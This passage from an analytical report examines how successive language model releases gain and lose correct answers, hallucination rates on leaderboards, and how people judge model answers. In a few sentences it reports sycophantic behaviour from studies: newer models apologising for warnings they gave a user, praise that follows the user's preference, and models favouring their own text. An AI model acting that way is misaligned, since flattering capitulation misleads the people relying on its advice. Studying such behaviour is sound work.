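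This choice made sense, since a question that every version always gets right can't reveal any change. But it means the churn of 12% to 24% doesn't apply to ordinary use. Someone whose questions are mostly easy for all three models would probably see far less churn. The screening could also have left out a benchmark with sudden reversals, because a question that one version always gets right and another always gets wrong falls outside the 10% to 90% band for both.

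Xu and Wu describe two other comparisons of GPT models. Toloka tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows with five runs each. A study of 18 models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 took one answer per question and gave each model a single level of ability. In the usual version of such a model, the chance of a right answer to question $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If $\theta$ goes up and every $a_i$ is positive, the chance goes up on every question. The estimated shifts between two versions therefore all point the same way, so these estimates can't test whether an upgrade brings losses together with gains. The study's authors acknowledge that this would require looking at the flips themselves.

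### Two upgrades of small models

Cacioli compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3 8B (with its reasoning mode off), asking each question ten times. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% for Llama and from 44.9% to 47.7% for Qwen. Churn was 21% of all questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen.

The two model families got worse in different subjects. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, where about two questions improved for every three that deteriorated. Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. The questions that changed for Llama had almost no relationship to those that changed for Qwen (a correlation of 0.11).

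Cacioli also compared the Llama results with what a single greedy answer per version would have shown. The single answers missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had changed according to the repeated answers. Of the 329 flips they showed, 83 (25%) were on questions with no reliable change. The paper's summary wrongly describes the 25% as a share of the unchanged questions, but only about 5% of those flipped.

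The GPT data give a similar result. For each question, Xu and Wu drew one of each model's 50 replies at random. Across the nine comparisons, an upgrade made the answers to a question reliably worse in 202 cases. The single replies showed a negative flip in 87 of these cases and a positive flip in ten. They showed 175 negative flips in total, and only about half of those were reliable losses.

### Weak points in the small-model study

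Cacioli decided what counts as a change with a *reliable change index*, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error:

$$RCI = \frac{\hat\pi_{\text{new}} - \hat\pi_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the observed share of right answers and $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the typical error in the difference between two such shares. A question counts as changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For Llama, the published error of 0.085 gives a threshold of 0.167 for the difference in shares, so a difference of two answers out of ten should count as a change.

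That is too lenient for questions in the middle of the range. If both versions have a pass probability of 0.5, their scores will differ by at least two out of ten about half the time by chance. The single value of $S_{\text{diff}}$ averages over all the questions, including hundreds that a model always got right or always got wrong, where there is little noise. Cacioli lists this as a limitation and reports that using separate values for each level of difficulty flags even more changes. But the extra changes may come from the easy and hard ends of the range, so they don't show that the single value is strict enough for the middle.

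The size of the changes is better evidence that most of them are real, at least for Qwen. The median shift among Qwen's questions that counted as changed was 0.90, or nine answers out of ten, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. For Llama, the median was 0.50.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many changes would appear by chance. Qwen's 306 gains exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results, 299, but its 254 losses did not, so he concludes that relabelling could have produced that many losses. If a fair coin decided whether each of Qwen's 560 changed questions was a gain or a loss, there would be at most about 299 losses 95% of the time. The same calculation for Llama's 426 changed questions gives about 230, close to the published threshold of 229. If the shuffling worked this way, it tested only whether gains outnumbered losses, not whether the changes themselves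 were noise. Qwen's gains and losses could not both have exceeded 299, because they total 560.

The Llama counts are also inconsistent. The paper gives 426 changed questions in one place and 321 gains and 270 losses in another, which add up to 591. The lower figure is more plausible. Cacioli excluded questions that both versions always got right or both always got wrong, which left 952. Among those that Llama 3 had rarely or nearly always got right, 268 changed. Only 311 questions fall between those two groups, fewer than the 323 additional changes that a total of 591 would require. But 426 is not quite consistent with the paper's other results either, because 56% of the 952 questions, or 537, reportedly shifted by at least two answers out of ten. The exact number of changed questions for Llama is therefore uncertain.

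*Regression to the mean* explains part of the pattern of gains and losses. If the old version got a question right ten times out of ten, its score on that question can't rise, and some of those perfect scores were partly luck. Among the questions whose scores changed in the Llama upgrade, all those with low old scores improved and all those with old scores of 80% or more got worse. Regression to the mean would produce something like this whatever the new version was like. It doesn't explain why Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law.

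### How much of the old region was lost

The questions with high scores are the closest approximation in Cacioli's data to the old version's reliable region, with the target set at 80%. Llama had 187 such questions, of which 105 (56%) deteriorated. Qwen had 218, of which about 81% deteriorated. Taken at face value, these figures mean the upgrades removed most of what users could rely on.

But the 187 leave out every question that both versions got right all ten times, and those are the clearest cases of reliability that survived. Llama 3 answered 524 questions correctly all ten times. Cacioli kept at most 187 of these, so he excluded at least 337. With those included, at most about 20% of the old region deteriorated ($105/524$). The same calculation for Qwen, which answered 763 questions correctly all ten times before the upgrade, gives at most about 23%. Losing a fifth of the region would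 still be serious for anyone who depended on it, but both limits are far below 56% and 81%.

Even these figures don't measure how many questions left the region. A question that fell from ten right answers to eight would count as deteriorated but still meet the target. A fall from eight to seven would put a question below the target, yet it wouldn't count as deteriorated.

Xu and Wu's rule has the same limitation. A question whose pass probability falls from 0.55 to 0.30 counts as worsened, though it was never in the region at a 90% target. The earlier example, a fall from 45 right answers to 38, doesn't count as worsened, though the observed score drops from 90% to 76%. None of these comparisons gives the number of questions above a fixed target before and after an upgrade, so none directly measures whether the region grew.

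Some pass probabilities fell in all nine of the GPT comparisons. This rules out the strongest claim a developer could make, that the new region contains the old one at every target, because, as shown earlier, that holds only if no pass probability falls. It doesn't show whether many questions cross one particular target, such as 90%.

Anyone could answer that from the GPT data, because Xu and Wu have published all the replies. Fifty answers per question allow a much cleaner count than ten. If a question's true pass probability is 0.8, the model has only about a 5% chance of getting at least 45 out of 50 right, compared with the 38% chance, calculated earlier, of getting at least nine out of ten. Questions with pass probabilities very close to the target would remain uncertain, and the result would still apply only to benchmarks chosen for their room to change.

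### Models that grade search results

Most of these tests have fixed answers, such as an option or a number. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studies upgrades on a task that calls for judgment, grading how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. Companies and researchers increasingly use models instead of people for this task. The paper compares grades from successive Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models with human grades, using the same two sets of instructions for every version. Under UMBRELA the model grades the passage directly, while under EXAM it works from a list of questions that a relevant passage should answer.

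Newer versions weren't consistently better. With the UMBRELA instructions, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade 55.8% of the time on the 2019 test set, and GPT-5 mini only 35.6%. With the EXAM instructions, the same upgrade raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A company therefore can't take another company's experience with the same upgrade as a guide, because their instructions may differ.

Yu and colleagues write that the change from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lost 28.0% of the older model's correct judgments. This must be a share of all judgments. Losing 28% of the correct ones would lower agreement by at most 16 points, and it fell by more than 20. Nearly half of the older model's correct judgments must therefore have gone. (This is the problem of denominators again.)

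In Yu and colleagues' figures, the upgrade from Llama 3 to 3.1 had a negative flip rate of 6.7%, which is nearly 30% of what Llama 3 had got right. Going back from 3.1 to 3 had a rate of 21.8%. The losses from the downgrade are the gains from the upgrade, so the difference of 15.1 points matches the rise in agreement. Yu and colleagues present this difference as a warning against switching to older, cheaper models. The warning is sound for this pair because Llama 3.1 was better, but it would be wrong for GPT-5 mini with UMBRELA.

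Small updates caused fewer negative flips. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the negative flip rate with UMBRELA was 2.3%. The rate may depend more on how far apart the versions are than on the upgrade itself, though one series of Gemini models isn't enough evidence to establish that.

The comparison uses one answer per question from each version, generated with greedy decoding. To check for noise, Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times on the 2019 set, and overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. But many individual grades could have changed between runs if the changes cancelled out, so the check doesn't establish how many of the flips between versions were real.

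The researchers also had Gemini 3.8 Flash read the reasoning behind Gemini's lost judgments and classify what went wrong. With UMBRELA, the most common fault (31% of cases) was giving too much weight to one aspect of the passage. With EXAM, in 18% of the newer models' failures, the reasoning was sound but the grade contradicted it. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand and the classifier was itself one of the models under study.

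### Whether confidence flags the lost answers

A user could tolerate lost answers if the new version were less confident about them. Sheng and Lu tested this on five upgrades of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They measured confidence by token probability, using the probability of the chosen option for multiple-choice questions and an average over the tokens for longer answers. They didn't ask the models how sure they were, and Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence can be quite different from token probability.

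Sheng and Lu first looked only at questions that the old version had answered correctly. On these questions, every error by the new version is a negative flip, and AUROC measures how well low confidence picks out the errors. On MMLU-Pro, AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.85 for the five upgrades, which is good. Over all the questions, without knowing which the old version had got right, AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

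Most of this fall was unavoidable. Low confidence is a sign that the new version may be wrong, but most of its errors are on questions that the old version also got wrong. Take the upgrade from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Out of 3,000 questions, the new version got about 1,692 wrong, and 365 of those were negative flips. Suppose a signal identified every one of the new version's errors perfectly but couldn't tell the negative flips from the other errors. It would rank each flip above the 1,308 right answers and level with the 1,327 other errors, so its AUROC for detecting flips would be

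$$\frac{1308 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1327}{2635} \approx 0.75.$$

Even perfect knowledge of the new version's errors would give only 0.75. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants to avoid wrong answers, but someone deciding whether to go back to the old version needs to know which of those errors it would also have made.

Confidence worked less well on harder tasks that need longer answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five upgrades.

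| Questions | Previously correct answers only | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge, multiple choice) | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 |
| GSM8K (simple math word problems) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 |

On competition mathematics, a user would be only slightly better off than with a coin toss in some of the upgrades. Sheng and Lu hypothesize, plausibly, that this is because a multiple-choice answer is one decision, while a long solution or a program can be fluent and probable throughout and still contain a fatal mistake.

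They also checked whether negative flips were questions on which the old version had low confidence. On MMLU-Pro they often were, and low confidence predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.64, which is close to chance. On multiple-choice tests, a good part of the negative flip rate may therefore come from lucky guesses that didn't repeat, and those answers were never in the reliable region. On programming, there is less reason to attribute the losses to luck, though the HumanEval results rest on only 10 to 17 flips per upgrade.

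Comparing the two versions may provide information that neither version's confidence does. Sheng and Lu measured how much more probable the same text was under one version than under the other. A large difference shows that the update changed the model's behaviour on that question. Adding such a measure to confidence helped for three of the five upgrades on MATH and for most of them on programming, although no single measure was best in every case. This approach requires running both versions and access to their token probabilities.

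### Sending risky questions back to the old version

A service that could spot likely negative flips could pass those questions to the old version and keep the new one for everything else. This *fallback* has a cost, because it also undoes some positive flips. If the service sends a set of questions back, the change in accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{negative flips repaired} - \text{positive flips undone}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

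Sending some questions back to the old version raises accuracy only if negative flips (questions the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) outnumber positive flips (the reverse) among those questions. When an upgrade raises overall accuracy, positive flips outnumber negative ones across all the questions, so sending back a random selection will lower accuracy on average.

Sheng and Lu sent back the riskiest 10% of questions and reported three cases. For the net change below, they chose the questions using a measure that compares the two versions.

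| Upgrade and questions | Flips repaired, comparing versions | Flips repaired, new version's confidence | Net change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 |

On GSM8K, comparing the versions repaired 12 negative flips, but the net change was negative, which implies that it also undid about 16 positive ones. Only the Gemma case shows a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or three problems on a test of 164. Using confidence repaired none of the flips in that case. Even this gain is optimistic, because Sheng and Lu chose which measure to use after seeing the results. They present the method only as a proof of concept.

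A fallback also requires the old version to remain available. As Xu and Wu point out, companies that sell access to models retire them on published schedules. Their customers then have to move to a successor, whether or not it still answers their questions.

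## What successive public releases show

Customers who have to move to a new version usually rely on public leaderboards and the developer's own report rather than asking the model hundreds of questions 50 times each. These sources mostly give averages over a whole test, which can't show which answers an upgrade lost. But they cover many more releases than the question-by-question studies do, and some count wrong answers separately from abstentions.

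### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. At launch, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The test doesn't use stated confidence. A model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. This is the same as Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 1, under which answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

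Let $a$ be the share of questions that a model gets right and $e$ the share it gets wrong. Accuracy is $a$, and the other two measures are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{e}{1-a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\,(a-e).$$

Artificial Analysis' page for the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, calls the index a net score, which runs from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which include partial answers and abstentions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as a share of all answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro. These can't both be shares of all answers, since they add up to 142%. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so about 40% of all its replies were wrong.

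Three invented models, each answering 100 questions, show how the measures can move apart.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 48 | 12 | 80% | −8 |
| B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 20% | +28 |
| C | 70 | 27 | 3 | 90% | +43 |

Model B answers the same questions correctly as Model A but abstains on 36 that A gets wrong, which alone cuts the hallucination rate from 80% to 20%. A user is better off with B because of these abstentions. Model C answers far more questions correctly than A and gives fewer wrong answers, yet its hallucination rate is higher because it almost never abstains when it can't answer correctly.

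The rate can rise even when a model's only change is one more correct answer. If C learns the answer to one of the three questions on which it abstained, it still has 27 wrong answers, but now out of 29 questions it did not answer correctly instead of 30, so its rate rises from 90% to 93%. This can lower C's score in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and the non-hallucination rate for 5%, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. If both enter as plain percentages, C gains 0.10 points for the new answer and loses about 0.16 for the higher rate.

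A program that always abstains has a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0. When the test came out, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four out of 40 models had a positive index, so a score of 0 would have beaten most of them. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A rate that low means the model almost never gives a wrong answer to a question it can't answer correctly, but the rate doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer.

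### Releases compared on AA-Omniscience

The next table gives several models' results on the test. Any two of the three published measures determine the third, so the values marked ≈ are calculated from rounded figures using the formulas above. The test changed from version 1 to version 1.1 in October 2026.

| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers (share of all questions) | Index |
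|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 81% | ≈49% | ≈−10 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 64% | ≈39% | ≈0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 88% | ≈40% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | ≈50% | ≈23% | ≈32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 61% | ≈62% | ≈24% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | ≈63% | ≈22% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | ≈69% | ≈22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | ≈59% | 11% | ≈5% | 54 |

The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The two models would tie in a ranking by accuracy, although GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions than Grok 4.

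The upgrade from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro is close to the change from A to B. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis reported accuracies of 56% and 55%, so the new version was no more accurate than the old one. Its hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to about 23%, almost entirely because the model stopped answering questions it would have got wrong.

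xAI's models also became more willing to abstain. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64%, and in April 2026 Artificial Analysis gave 22% for Grok 4.20 and 17% for an updated version of it. (A news article, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrongly treats the 22% as a share of all questions. It also gives Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 4.2%, but Artificial Analysis has 11% for Carbon and 4% for its sibling Argon.) OpenAI's gain was in knowledge, at least on the accuracy figures. GPT-5.5 reached 57%, up from 39% for GPT-5.

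Comparing Claude Fable 5 with 5.1 is harder because the questions changed between them. Version 1.1 of the test removed questions that no longer separated the models because they had become too easy. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, 20 wrong and abstains on 20, and the testers then remove 20 of those it got right. Its accuracy drops from 60% to 50% and its index from 40 to 25, even though the model hasn't changed. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate counts only wrong answers and abstentions. The hallucination rate is therefore the safest of the three measures to compare across the two sets of questions.

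On that measure, Fable 5.1 looks slightly worse than Fable 5, at about 69% against 63%, even though it is more accurate on a harder set of questions. Rounding makes each rate uncertain by about four points, so the increase is likely but not certain. Opus improved more clearly. At the same effort setting, Opus 5 answered 60% of the old questions correctly, and Opus 5.5 answered 66% of the harder ones correctly. The best index score rose from 37 for Opus 5 to 48 for Opus 5.5.

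Of Google's two autumn models, Carbon answers more questions correctly but also hallucinates more. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It isn't among the three highest net scores, so its index can be no higher than about 46 and its accuracy must be below 50%. Carbon's accuracy is about 59%, and its hallucination rate is nearly three times Argon's. Carbon scores higher on the index because its extra right answers far outnumber its extra wrong ones.

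Carbon's leaderboard results also don't establish how large its reliable region is. If we ignore partial answers, about 93% of the answers it chose to give were right, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1. But by the bound given earlier, a 93% average is possible even if about 70% of the questions it answers have a pass probability below 90%. Someone who checks every answer may prefer Fable 5.1, because it gets about nine more questions per 100 right, but someone who can't check would do better with Carbon, which gives about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100.

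There is little sign that developers raised their scores by training heavily on the public questions, a common worry about leaderboards. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. Models trained heavily on the public questions should have done noticeably better on those.

### What OpenAI reported about its own models

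Developers publish similar figures when they release a model, usually in a document called a *system card*. They choose which tests to report, and outsiders often can't repeat them. Still, some of OpenAI's figures are unflattering to its newer models.

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about public figures. Later that year, OpenAI's article on the hallucination paper by Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini on SimpleQA with GPT-5-thinking-mini, a small model from the next generation. The table's abstention figures for PersonQA rest on the assumption that OpenAI, unlike Artificial Analysis, reports both accuracy and hallucination rate as shares of all questions.

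| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | PersonQA | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | PersonQA | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | PersonQA | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall than o1, and so makes more correct and more incorrect ones. A user of o3 would get more questions answered correctly, but each answer would be less likely to be right. In Han and colleagues' results, o3's stated confidence was much lower than o1's on both question sets. The questions and prompts were different from OpenAI's, but a model with lower stated confidence evidently doesn't always abstain more often.

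On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini's accuracy was two percentage points lower than that of the older o4-mini, but its rate of wrong answers was 49 points lower. OpenAI used this comparison to show why models shouldn't be ranked by accuracy, which would put o4-mini first. The comparison is fair but incomplete. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more often, but more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

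With GPT-5, OpenAI also reported a test of whether a model notices that it can't know the answer. The testers removed the images from questions about charts. o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the test is an easy version of the problem, like the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, because the missing image is a clear sign that a model wouldn't have when it misremembers a court case.

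### Long conversations and search results

Short factual questions leave little room for partly wrong answers. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, uses three-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. It starts from 950 questions, and another model plays the user and asks two follow-ups to each. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the hallucination rate was 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. (The rate doesn't use Artificial Analysis' denominator, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

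The rate fell by 18 points between versions. Web search lowered GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate by almost as much again, to 38.2%, and halved Claude Opus 4.5's from about 60% to about 30%. A customer who upgrades and turns on search at the same time can't tell how much each change contributed.

Search was best at preventing made-up sources. For Claude Opus 4.5, it lowered the error rate for references on research questions from 38.6% to 7%. Even with search, the cited source failed to support the claim in 29.5% of cases. A user who only checks that a source exists would miss most of these errors.

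Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, changed in a way that makes this worse. For the *New York Times*, the startup Oumi put the SimpleQA questions to Google Search in October, when the summaries used Gemini 2, and again in February, after the change to Gemini 3. The share of right answers rose from 85% to 91%. But among the right answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all questions with an answer that was both right and supported:

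$$0.85 \times 0.63 \approx 0.54 \quad\text{before the change,}\qquad 0.91 \times 0.44 \approx 0.40 \quad\text{after it.}$$

The summaries became more accurate, but a user who checked the links could have confirmed fewer of them. Google called the study seriously flawed, and said that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. OpenAI also built SimpleQA from questions that at least one model had failed, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. Both rounds used the same questions, so these problems don't explain why support fell between them. Support may have fallen because Google changed other parts of its search system in those four months. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI model, which makes mistakes.

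### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

People have argued about whether upgrades make models worse since at least July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. In one, the model had to think step by step and then say whether a number was prime. In the paper's first edition, accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

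Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. On such a test, a program that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, though neither can do any mathematics. A change in the model's default answer could therefore look like a collapse in ability. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence that the model had lost capability. The model responded differently to certain prompts, and users needed slightly different prompts to get the same performance.

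Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include as many composite numbers as primes. Accuracy on the balanced test fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, the figures people usually quote today. The revision answers part of the objection. Someone who gives the same answer every time gets 50% on a balanced test, so the June result looks like a default answer or guessing, but the March result does not. The two versions did perform differently with this prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the June version being less likely to follow the instruction to reason step by step, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the ability was still there.

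The distinction matters a great deal to someone deciding whether the new model is worth using, because rewording the prompt may bring the old answers back. It matters little to a company whose software sends a fixed prompt, since the questions it used to get right will stay wrong until someone rewrites that prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol's losses on strictly graded formatting raised the same problem three years later.

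### Weaknesses that faded and weaknesses that grew

Zou returned to the subject in November 2026, this time to study more broadly how long published findings about language models stay true. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the set-ups of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and estimated how much of it was left. On their scale, 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has gone. They call a finding *expired* if a fifth or less of the effect remains.

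| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, abandoning a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Errors in niche subjects, invented software packages, questions that need two linked facts |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | Models favouring their own text, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven random numbers |

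Invented citations have fallen the most visibly. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. This agrees with HalluHard, where search removed most of the false references. Citing a real source that doesn't support the claim is a separate and harder problem.

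When findings about language models became outdated, they did so after about 16 months on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. Models' tendency to overcomplicate simple mathematical problems lasted only about six weeks after its discovery. In the same article, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University cautioned that fake references in scientific papers have nevertheless increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, and not always the newest ones.

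The study has not been peer reviewed. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, argues that waiting for review would probably have made the results stale. That is a fair defence of publishing quickly, but there are other reasons not to treat the 44% of findings that expired as solved problems. Widely cited findings tend to be striking, and striking results are often weaker when repeated, even on the same model. The original prompts are also public, so a developer can train a model to count the letters in "strawberry" without making it better at similar tasks that nobody has written about. The verdicts come from trend lines over 20 models, so an expired weakness can still be strong in one of them.

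For reliable answers, the most relevant entry is the one on niche subjects, which AA-Omniscience mostly tests. Errors on these subjects have diminished but not disappeared. Some of the older results described earlier, such as those of Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues on models from 2020 to 2023, may also become outdated.

Other work also suggests that the finding about models abandoning right answers is out of date. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of sixty models, found that each generation held its position better than the last, including within the same company. The paper acknowledges that newer models are also more capable (the rank correlation is 0.92), so the results can't show whether the improvement comes from being newer or from being more capable. The improvement also depended on the subject. When a user announced that she was leaving nursing school one semester before the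 end, every GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model warned her twice and then apologised for the warnings.

A small change in wording can have the opposite effect after an upgrade. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, added "right?" to the end of statements and measured how often models endorsed them. This changed endorsement by up to 32 points, making older models more likely to agree and newer ones more likely to object. A user who has learned to discount an older model's agreement with leading questions would be correcting in the wrong direction if she did the same with a newer one.

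### What else changes when the model does

All these comparisons treat a release as one change, but several things usually change at once. The Claude Fable models are a good example, because they pass some requests to another model. In August, Artificial Analysis' label for Fable 5 named Opus 4.8 as this fallback. By November, Opus 5 was answering most requests about research biology and drug development in Fable's place, according to the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *ИИ для ученых* (2026). Part of any difference between Fable 5 and its successors may therefore come from the stand-in. (The newspaper also lists Fable 5.2, a newer release than the Fable 5.1 in the table above.)

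Effort settings matter less than the version, at least in the one case where the figures allow a comparison. Opus 5 had an index of 37 at its highest setting and 35 at the next one down. That two-point gap is small compared with the 11-point rise to Opus 5.5, but it is as large as many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Search can matter more than the version, since it changed Claude Opus 4.5's result on HalluHard by about 30 points.

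Running the old and new versions side by side on the same questions, with the same settings, solves this problem only while the old version is available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models named in its own study could no longer be queried on 17 August 2026. When a test changes after a model becomes unavailable, as AA-Omniscience did in October, nobody can find out how that model would have done on the new questions.

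Averages from one reply per question also don't show whether a model would answer a question correctly every time. Humanity's First Exam, a test from Google DeepMind, addresses this more directly by measuring how often models get easy questions right on every try. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported in December that a competitor's model had the best score, 92.4%. The test comes closer to measuring the reliable region than anything on AA-Omniscience, although its standard gets stricter as the number of tries grows. A model with a 0.99 probability of answering a question correctly has a 90% chance of being right on all of ten tries, but only a 37% chance on all of a hundred. To measure an upgrade, the examiners would have to keep the questions and the number of tries fixed, and publish which questions each version failed.

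## Experiments with the people who rely on the answers

A wrong answer does little harm if the person who asked doesn't believe it. Benchmarks can't measure what people believe, so researchers have run experiments with paid volunteers and professionals. The language models in the experiments below date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date, but how people judge answers may have changed less.

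### What people believe after reading an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini were right. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions.

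Participants never saw a confidence figure. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, that confidence was the token probability of the chosen option, and for trivia questions it came from Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false test.

Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference between people's calibration and the model's, whereas this report uses it for mean stated confidence minus accuracy, as defined earlier. According to UC Irvine (2025), Mark Steyvers also uses "discrimination gap" for the corresponding difference in how well people and models tell right answers from wrong ones. The next part explains the last column of the table.

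| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

When people read ordinary explanations of GPT-3.5's answers, their confidence in the answers differed from the model's accuracy by about 26 points on average, mainly because they were too confident. They were also little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's token probabilities distinguished the two much better, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers to doubt.

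Part of the overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. The researchers included more questions on which the model was unsure, to get an even spread of internal confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident by 22 points, which is more than the measured error of 16.5. The low AUROC is better evidence of a problem, because people could still have given the harder questions lower ratings.

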